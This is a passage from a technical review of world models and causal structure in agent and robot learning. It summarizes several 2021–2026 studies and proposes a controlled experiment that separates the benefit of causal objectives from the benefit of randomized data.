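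This is good evidence that an ordinary prediction loss can raise return. Agents trained with this loss also became much better at predicting the results of another model's commands. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed this ability, even though it raised success, so a policy can improve without getting better at predicting terminal output.

As in the example of the robot and the lamp, the results depended on the weight λ. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well, but at 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some agents produced output that was easy to predict but useless. Too much weight on prediction can therefore spoil the data as well as the features, because the agent's own commands generate the text it learns to predict.

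### Robots that predict video while learning to act

A vision-language-action model is a reactive policy that maps images and instructions directly to movements. A world action model also learns to predict future images. Some world action models, such as FastWAM, skip this prediction when the robot acts and use it only as an auxiliary loss during training.

*CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) modifies FastWAM to make it less sensitive to changes in appearance. It adds a history of recent images and features from V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video model whose parameters stay fixed. It also adds a network that learns to predict how those features will change. "Causal" in the full name, Causal Semantic World Action Model, refers to this use of past observations and time-ordered attention. The method doesn't estimate a causal graph or correct for confounding.

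One test compared CSWAM and FastWAM on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Both models trained on demonstrations in clean scenes and were then tested in scenes with randomized appearance. CSWAM succeeded 45.18% of the time and FastWAM 10.16%. Both had first trained on a large collection of robot data, and without that earlier training, success was 9.36% for CSWAM and 1.82% for FastWAM.

Liu and colleagues tested FastWAM and CSWAM on real robots that sorted toys and folded a towel with new surroundings, lighting and objects. Average success over 120 trials per model was 27.5% with FastWAM and 70.0% with CSWAM. The difference was smallest in the hardest towel-folding condition, where CSWAM succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and FastWAM in none.

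These comparisons change the features, the history and the prediction target at once. Liu and colleagues tested some components separately, but only after training on both clean and randomized scenes. Removing the history lowered performance by less than 2 percentage points, as did replacing V-JEPA's features with those of DINOv3, an image model. These small differences can't explain the much larger gain in unfamiliar scenes. None of these tests kept the new features and history but removed the loss for predicting future features.

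Other methods produce similar gains. *ST-WAM* (2026) combines DINOv3 features with a history of images, and reports 61.5% success on real robots under visual shifts, compared with 25.8% for FastWAM. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) corrupts parts of the training images but otherwise keeps the same data, network and procedure for choosing actions. Average success over five real-robot tasks under visual shifts rose from 15.3% to 68.0%. The percentages don't rank the methods, because the robots and tasks differ, but they show that an ordinary predictor can become much more robust without any new causal component.

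Comparisons with reactive policies are less clear. According to a survey summarized in The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, predictive models generalize better to unfamiliar objects and settings. Liu and colleagues collected mixed results. After training on both clean and randomized scenes, CSWAM averaged 94.5%, the best reactive policy 93.9%, and FastWAM 91.9%.

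On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with seven kinds of shift, CSWAM averaged 77.1%, the reactive policy X-VLA 71.4% and FastWAM 51.5%. When the robot started in a different position, X-VLA scored 89.7% and CSWAM 52.1%. Prediction therefore doesn't guarantee greater robustness, but these scores don't measure its effect, because the systems also differ in many other ways, including network design and pretraining.

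### Practice in a simulated environment

The Qwen team also used its specialized world model as a simulator to train separate agents on everyday digital tasks. This training raised scores on the two benchmarks of digital work from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose language model, ran the simulation instead, the scores were almost unchanged, at 66.7 and 47.8. This supports the idea that better prediction leads to higher return, though the two simulators may also differ in other ways.

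For web search, the team had the world model invent fictional worlds with consistent facts that agents could not already know. They designed the simulated search results to leave out details, so agents had to open the pages to find them. This training raised an agent's score on WideSearch from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained for a similar time with a live search engine. The agent trained in simulation learned to open more pages per task, while the one trained with live search learned to open fewer. The simulation therefore helped partly because it was harder than the real search engine, not because it predicted that engine more accurately.

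A simulator can also prepare an agent for new rules. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, trained a version of DreamerV3 on small games with written manuals. In some training games, one character always chased the agent, one fled and one stood still. A test game might have three chasers. The agent can read about the change in the manual, much as the theorem by Richens and Everitt assumes. Policies trained inside the model did better on unseen games than the alternatives in several settings. An earlier agent with a language-based world model failed on such games, so a world model alone was not enough. Nguyen and Lee attribute the difference to a component that matches each sentence in the manual to a character.

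### Comparing proposed actions

A world model can also improve a robot's choice of actions without changing its policy. At each decision, *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) takes five short action sequences from π₀, a pretrained reactive robot policy, and adds eight simple movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper. A world model predicts the result of each candidate, a separate model scores the predicted images for progress on the task, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring candidate. None of the models was trained on data from the test environment.

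The table shows success at picking up and placing four unfamiliar objects, over 80 trials per method.

| Candidates | How the robot chose | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence from π₀ | No comparison | 23.75% |
| Several sequences from π₀ | Predicted results | 42.5% |
| Simple movements only | Predicted results | 0% |
| Sequences from π₀ and simple movements | At random | 0% |
| Sequences from π₀ and simple movements | Predicted results | 66.25% |

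Choosing at random among π₀'s own proposals would be equivalent to using a single one, so the rise from 23.75% to 42.5% measures the benefit of ranking them. The rest of the gain comes from the simple movements, which help only when the system can choose them at the right moment. The comparison doesn't separate the world model's contribution from the scoring model's, because none of the alternatives scored actions without predicting their results. The world model is an ordinary predictor, trained to minimize its error on recorded robot and human movements.

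The system took about 13 seconds to make each decision, although running the predictions in parallel would reduce this. The scoring model sometimes chose badly because different outcomes looked alike from the only available camera.

DreamSteer always compares the predicted results, but an agent that decides for itself may not. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language agents an exact copy of their environment in which to try actions first. Most of the nine models did worse on average with this option, though the GPT-5 models were exceptions. Across these and other tasks, some agents used simulation less than 1% of the time, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Because the copy predicted the effects of actions perfectly, the failure lay in how the agents used the predictions. The models date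 from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Hidden causes in connected services

Agents that work across several computer services can face confounding. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose records show payments before shipments. A payment may authorize the shipment, or a hidden event may trigger both. Both explanations can fit the same records, but they imply different results if the agent makes a payment itself.

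Let z stand for the model's inputs, including the action. Let μ_obs(z) be the average outcome in the records and μ_int(z) the average when somebody sets the action from outside. A model that minimizes squared error on unlimited records predicts μ_obs. Its expected error under intervention is then

E[(y − μ_obs)²] = E[(y − μ_int)²] + E[(μ_int − μ_obs)²].

The cross term disappears because y − μ_int averages to zero for every z. The first term on the right is the error of the best possible predictor with these inputs. The second is the extra error from learning the observational average, and more records can't remove it. For the treated patients in the earlier example, this extra error is (0.75 − 0.63)² = 0.0144. The result requires a backdoor path that the inputs don't block, and Song and Cai also assume that this path makes the observational and interventional averages differ.

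Errors can build up from one service to the next. If each handover goes wrong at least 6% of the time, a prediction across ten services (nine handovers) fails at least 1 − 0.94⁹ ≈ 43% of the time.

Song and Cai confirmed in simulations that the sequence model's disadvantage grew with the strength of the hidden factor. However, they gave that factor as an input to the best causal model but not to the sequence model. A causal model without the input did very badly when the hidden factor was strong, and an ordinary predictor with the input might have done as well as the best causal model. They also changed the factor's average between training and testing, and setting an action would not by itself cause that change.

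Their tests with language models put causal information in the prompt instead of training the models to predict it. On API-Bank, where agents call software functions in a required order, agents succeeded 3.61% of the time with ordinary records, 4.64% with causal links the method discovered and 5.67% with the true links. If the 582 evaluations were split equally among the three conditions, these rates correspond to 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 194. The increase supports the idea that causal links help when they match the steps an agent has to take, but it is far too small to establish it.

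Song and Cai found that in customer-service dialogues, agents did worse with causal links added to the prompt than with a simpler prompt. The links became helpful when they added a short instruction to stay focused on the customer's main goal. In a text-based household environment, as they raised the share of correct links from none to all, the success rate went from 30% to 45%, 20%, 35% and then 40%, with no clear trend. More accurate causal information did not reliably produce better decisions, though most of these tests used a single run and can't rule out a modest benefit.

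## Separating the benefit of causal structure from the benefit of interventional data

Comparisons of causal and ordinary methods often change more than the causal structure, as in Song and Cai's simulations. The causal method may also have extra inputs or labels, more varied data, a different network or more computation, and any of these alone could produce a gain. Ding and colleagues, for example, introduced their causal layer together with a new multi-stage training procedure.

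Suppose a robot learns from passive recordings with an ordinary objective and succeeds at 40% of tasks after a distribution shift. A second robot learns from random experiments with a causal objective and succeeds at 70%. If a third robot learns from the random experiments with the ordinary objective and succeeds at 67%, then changing the data alone produces 27 points of the 30-point gain. Without the third robot, the whole gain would look like a benefit of the causal objective.

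Real data can have a large effect too. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) let agents explore without reward, added a task's rewards to the records afterwards, and then trained policies offline. On these data, standard algorithms matched or beat algorithms designed for offline learning.

### Demonstrations with a controlled share of random actions

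In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) varied the data and the causal graph separately in three simulated tasks where several agents have to coordinate. In Two-Door, the agents open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, they reach their goals without colliding. In Giveway, they pass each other in a narrow corridor using a recess in the wall.

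Trained experts provided the demonstrations, but each agent sometimes took a random action instead of the expert's. With k possible actions, the probability of action a was

(1 − s) · π_expert(a) + s/k.

Here s is the share of random actions, not the state. It ranged from almost zero to 0.99.

Experts who coordinate share an intention that the records omit, so one agent's action is a clue to what the others are doing. If two agents always move together, a model can't tell which of them opened the door. Ghosh and colleagues prove that including every agent's action in the model's inputs removes this confounding:

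P(y | h, do(a)) = Σ_b P(y | h, a, b) · P(b | h),

where y is the next state, h the history, a one agent's action and b the actions of the others. The proof assumes that the intention affects the next state only through the actions. The random actions are then needed for positivity, because the data must contain each combination of actions. The study therefore does not cover confounders like severity in the medical records, which also affected recovery directly.

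An algorithm called PCMCI+ then looked for the causal graph. It tests whether a current variable still helps to predict a next-step variable once other relevant variables are known, and gives each possible arrow a p-value. The method turns this p-value into a gate between 0 and 1. With its temperature parameter set to 1, the gate is

0.005 / (0.005 + p),

so a p-value of 0.0001 gives 0.98 and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.01. The world model multiplies each input by the gate of that input's strongest arrow.

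This mask is cruder than the one in Causal Dynamics Learning because it either keeps an input for every prediction or removes it from all of them. In Two-Door, it kept 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs. The graph-free baseline was the same kind of network without the mask, trained on the same data.

### Random actions improved both the graph and the predictions

As the share of random actions rose, the discovered graphs came closer to the true ones. Predictions for agents following an adversarial policy very different from the experts' also improved, with errors up to a hundred times smaller in Navigation. Adding demonstrations with the same share of random actions generally helped much less. Two-Door was an exception, since its predictions improved clearly with s only after Ghosh and colleagues increased the data from about 84,000 transitions to 2 million.

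Models with better graphs tended to predict better, but the random actions were a common cause of both, much as the season affected both the sprinkler and the path. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the graph was responsible for better predictions across 1,240 trained models and 295 datasets. Among comparable models, the correlation between errors in the graph and errors in prediction under the adversarial policy was 0.59. It was 0.69 for the graph-free model, even though that model never received the graph found in its data. With the share of random actions held fixed, the correlation fell to −0.01.

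The direct comparison supported the same conclusion, since the masked model was not significantly better overall than the graph-free one under full observation. The difference may vary by setting, because the paper's error plots show the masked model roughly ten times more accurate in Giveway and Navigation at the highest share of random actions. A mask that leaves most inputs open is also a weak test of how much a good graph could help.

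### How much randomness is enough?

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the model's worst-case error is at most a term of order

O(1/√(N · sⁿ)),

plus the error that remains because the network is imperfect. N is the number of recorded transitions and n the number of agents.

The formula follows from how often the data contain each joint action. With two agents and five actions each, each pair of actions has probability at least (s/5)², which is 0.0004 at s = 0.1 (once in 2,500 visits to a state) and 0.01 at s = 0.5 (once in 100). Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the bound five times smaller, as would collecting 25 times as much data at s = 0.1. With four agents, the same increase in s makes the bound 25 times smaller, and matching that at s = 0.1 would take 625 times as much data.

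The calculation doesn't depend on the graph, so the bound also applies to the graph-free model. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that every state keeps occurring in the data. Too much randomness can undermine that assumption. In Giveway, data with s = 0.99 covered only 13% of the states in which the agents have to coordinate. When the test policy was close to the experts', models trained with s between 0.25 and 0.5 predicted best.

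A second bound limits the error in a policy's estimated value, but it is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies the worst transition error by 19,800. Since no return can exceed 100, the bound is informative only if that transition error is below about 0.005.

### Where the graph helped

The graph helped when the agents saw only part of the room and the layout changed. In a longer version of the Two-Door room, the masked model's error was typically 0.53 times that of the graph-free model. When the agents saw the whole room, the mask made predictions in this layout worse because it removed useful information. Rotating the room by 90 degrees eliminated the benefit, probably because the mask was tied to horizontal and vertical coordinates whose meaning had changed.

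The mask helped most under a state shift in which the blue door was open and the red one closed, a combination that the task normally rules out. Both models predicted the doors very badly, but the masked model's error in predicting the agents was 0.007 times the other model's, because the mask kept the misleading door information out of that prediction. The mask made no difference when agents who walked into a wall reappeared on the opposite side. This is a mechanism shift, and a model can't infer the new rule just from knowing which variables matter.

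Ghosh and colleagues also corrupted the mask, which made predictions worse than using no mask. In tic-tac-toe, masks with the right number of arrows in random places gave errors up to 100,000 times larger than the true mask did. This shows that a wrong graph is harmful, but not that the right one is better than none. A random mask may, for example, hide a square's own previous value, which any model needs to predict the square well.

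### Tic-tac-toe: varying actions, boards and turns

Random actions lead to new states and also show what different actions do in the same state. To separate these effects in tic-tac-toe, Ghosh and colleagues built a training set with the same boards as a randomized set but only the expert's move on each board. Models trained on the randomized set predicted unfamiliar moves better in every comparison. Another set varied the moves only on the few boards that occur in the expert's game. Models with a causal mask could still predict most unfamiliar moves after training on this set.

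Here the mask worked separately for each square, and the graph mattered even though the whole board was visible. In normal play, the board determines whose turn it is, and random moves don't break this correlation, as with the doors that an agent can't repaint. The model without a mask predicted poorly when O opened the game or a player moved twice in a row, and more random moves in training made it worse. The masked model predicted these illegal moves as accurately as legal ones. A correct graph can therefore improve predictions where more exploration does not.

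This game also provides the study's only measure close to return, which is a planner's regret. The planner simulated many continuations of each legal move and chose the move with the best average result. Regret was the game value lost by that choice. When O moved first, the planner with the masked model came close to one that used the true rules. Looking further ahead did not help the planner with the unmasked model. When marks fell down the board after a player placed them, every model failed, including one with the true graph of the original game.

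These planning results, averaged over five training runs, suggest that a graph can improve decisions after some shifts, but the game is tiny. The main experiments measured only graph recovery and prediction, so they can't show whether the graph would have raised return in the coordination tasks.

### Keeping the data fixed and changing the architecture

In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) gave every model the same kind of data, 1,000 sequences of 100 images each from an agent acting at random. In one environment, heavy blocks push lighter ones. In the other, changing an object's color can change the colors of other objects according to a causal graph.

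Monolithic models compressed the whole image into one vector. Modular models had a vector and a separate transition network for each object. A graph neural network also had a vector for each object but represented only pairwise interactions. None of these models received the true graph, and the modular model could let every object affect every other. The benchmark therefore tests the value of dividing a scene into objects more than the value of knowing which arrows are missing from the graph.

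The models with separate objects generally predicted better, especially in larger or more complex environments, but the result depended on the training loss. The table shows how often each model's prediction ten steps ahead identified the true state among those in the test set, in environments with three blocks. Likelihood training included reconstructing the image, while contrastive training taught the model to distinguish the true next state from unrelated ones.

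| Model | Likelihood training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (monolithic) | 52.0% | 34.4% |
| Graph neural network | 8.2% | 72.1% |
| Modular | 48.7% | 90.6% |

The modular model performed far better than the autoencoder with contrastive training but had no advantage with likelihood training. Researchers who tested only one loss could easily credit the architecture alone for an effect that also depends on the loss.

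To measure control, Ke and colleagues kept each world model fixed and trained a separate network to predict reward from its features. A simple planner then predicted the result of every action and chose the action with the highest predicted immediate reward. Modular models also did better at control in almost all versions of the color environment.

However, good prediction did not reliably lead to good control, which is another case of objective mismatch. In the block environment, most models predicted fairly well but controlled the blocks only slightly better than random actions, especially with five objects. In one setting, an autoencoder with very good long-range predictions did much worse at control than object-based models that predicted less accurately.

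### The causal model's advantage depends on what changed

One hypothesis held that the model with the correct causal direction always adapts fastest to a mechanism shift, because it may need to correct only the mechanism that changed. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues tested this with two variables in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2021).

Suppose a disease X affects a symptom Y, and each has K possible values. The causal model stores P(x) and P(y | x), while a reversed model stores P(y) and P(x | y). Both initially fit the old data perfectly and then learn from the same new data, so any difference in how fast they learn must come from how they factor the joint distribution.

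If the disease becomes more common, the causal model has to change only the K numbers that represent P(x). The reversed model has to change K² + K numbers. Le Priol and colleagues show that the speed of learning depends mainly on δ, the squared distance between a model's old parameters and the ones it needs. After T new observations, the expected error is at most

(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T),

where c sets the size of the learning steps and B is the largest possible gradient. They prove that δ is at least K times as large for the reversed model. With K = 20 and the best c for each model, the reversed model needs at least 20 times as many observations for the bound to guarantee the same error.

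The advantage can disappear if an intervention changes the effect instead, for example by setting the symptom regardless of the disease. The causal model then has to replace P(y | x) for every value of x, and whether it starts closer to its new parameters depends on the old and new distributions.

Le Priol and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of distributions with K = 20. When they drew the causal model's probabilities uniformly at random, the causal model adapted faster after a change to the cause, but the reversed model adapted faster after a change to the effect. When they drew the probabilities in a way that made many of them close to zero, the causal model had only a slight advantage after a change to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after a change to the effect. A benchmark that changes only causes would therefore favor causal models. These experiments measured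 how fast prediction improved and did not test how well an agent acted.

### A decisive experiment

To separate the effect of the causal objective from the effect of the data, researchers would need to test each objective with each kind of data. The passive data could be the earlier records of a human operator who pushes heavy blocks harder, where the records omit the blocks' weights. To collect the randomized data, a machine would start with the same blocks in the same positions but choose each push at random.

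| | Passive data | Randomized data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | Predict what followed the operator's push | Predict what followed the random push |
| Causal objective | Also estimate effects and causal arrows, using stated assumptions | Also estimate effects and causal arrows, using the experiments |

With passive data, the causal method must not receive labels from experiments in the simulator, since those labels are interventional data. It could, for example, use the push the operator intended if the machine sometimes executed a different one, but then the ordinary model should also receive the intended push as an input.

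With randomized data, both objectives have the same correct answer about the effect of a push. Any remaining benefit of the causal objective must come from how it organizes the model, or from what the model learns from it about variables the pushes don't change, such as a block's color.

All the models should have the same size, number of training steps and budget for tuning. The total computation should also match, including the cost of finding the graph. Two further controls, run on both kinds of data, would test whether the causal content matters:

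- A shuffled graph with the same number of arrows. It should keep each variable's arrow to its own next value, so that it is not useless from the start. The ordinary model serves as the comparison without a graph.
- A non-causal auxiliary loss with equally informative labels from the same source. These should be about as hard to predict as the causal ones, because the counts in Alchemy may have helped partly by being easy to learn.

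The researchers would then test the policies separately after each kind of shift. For a policy shift, the robot would have to push faster than in the training data. For a state shift, the blocks would start near the edge of the table. For mechanism shifts, the researchers would change friction in one test and the weights of the blocks in another, because the causal model's advantage may depend on which variable changes. The robot can't detect a change in friction until it pushes something, so the researchers should measure return both immediately and after a fixed number of practice pushes.

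Return should be the main outcome. Measures of graph recovery and of prediction under intervention would help explain a failure. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) proposes a similar comparison with matched data and computation, and argues that the case for causal structure is overstated if monolithic models do equally well on unfamiliar interventions. However, Kim would score the models' answers about interventions rather than the return.

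The experiment would need far more than the three to five runs common in this field. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 63 runs per condition. Detecting whether the causal objective helps 5 points more with one kind of data than with the other takes about 126 runs for each of the four combinations of objective and data. A small simulated environment is therefore more suitable than real robots.

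The results could differ between shifts, so the table below applies to each shift separately.

| Pattern of returns | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Randomized data help, and the objective makes no difference | Developers should collect more varied data; the causal objective is unnecessary |
| The causal objective helps with both kinds of data and beats both controls | Causal training has a benefit of its own |
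| The causal objective helps only with passive data | Its assumptions can partly replace experiments, provided they are true |
| The causal objective helps only with randomized data | The agent needs experiments to learn the right causal facts, but also benefits from learning them explicitly |
| The non-causal loss helps just as much | The gain comes from additional training signal |
| The shuffled graph helps just as much | The gain comes from restricting the inputs, not from the correct arrows |
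| Graph recovery or prediction improves, but return does not | The policy does not use the better model, or the improvement concerns facts that don't affect its decisions |
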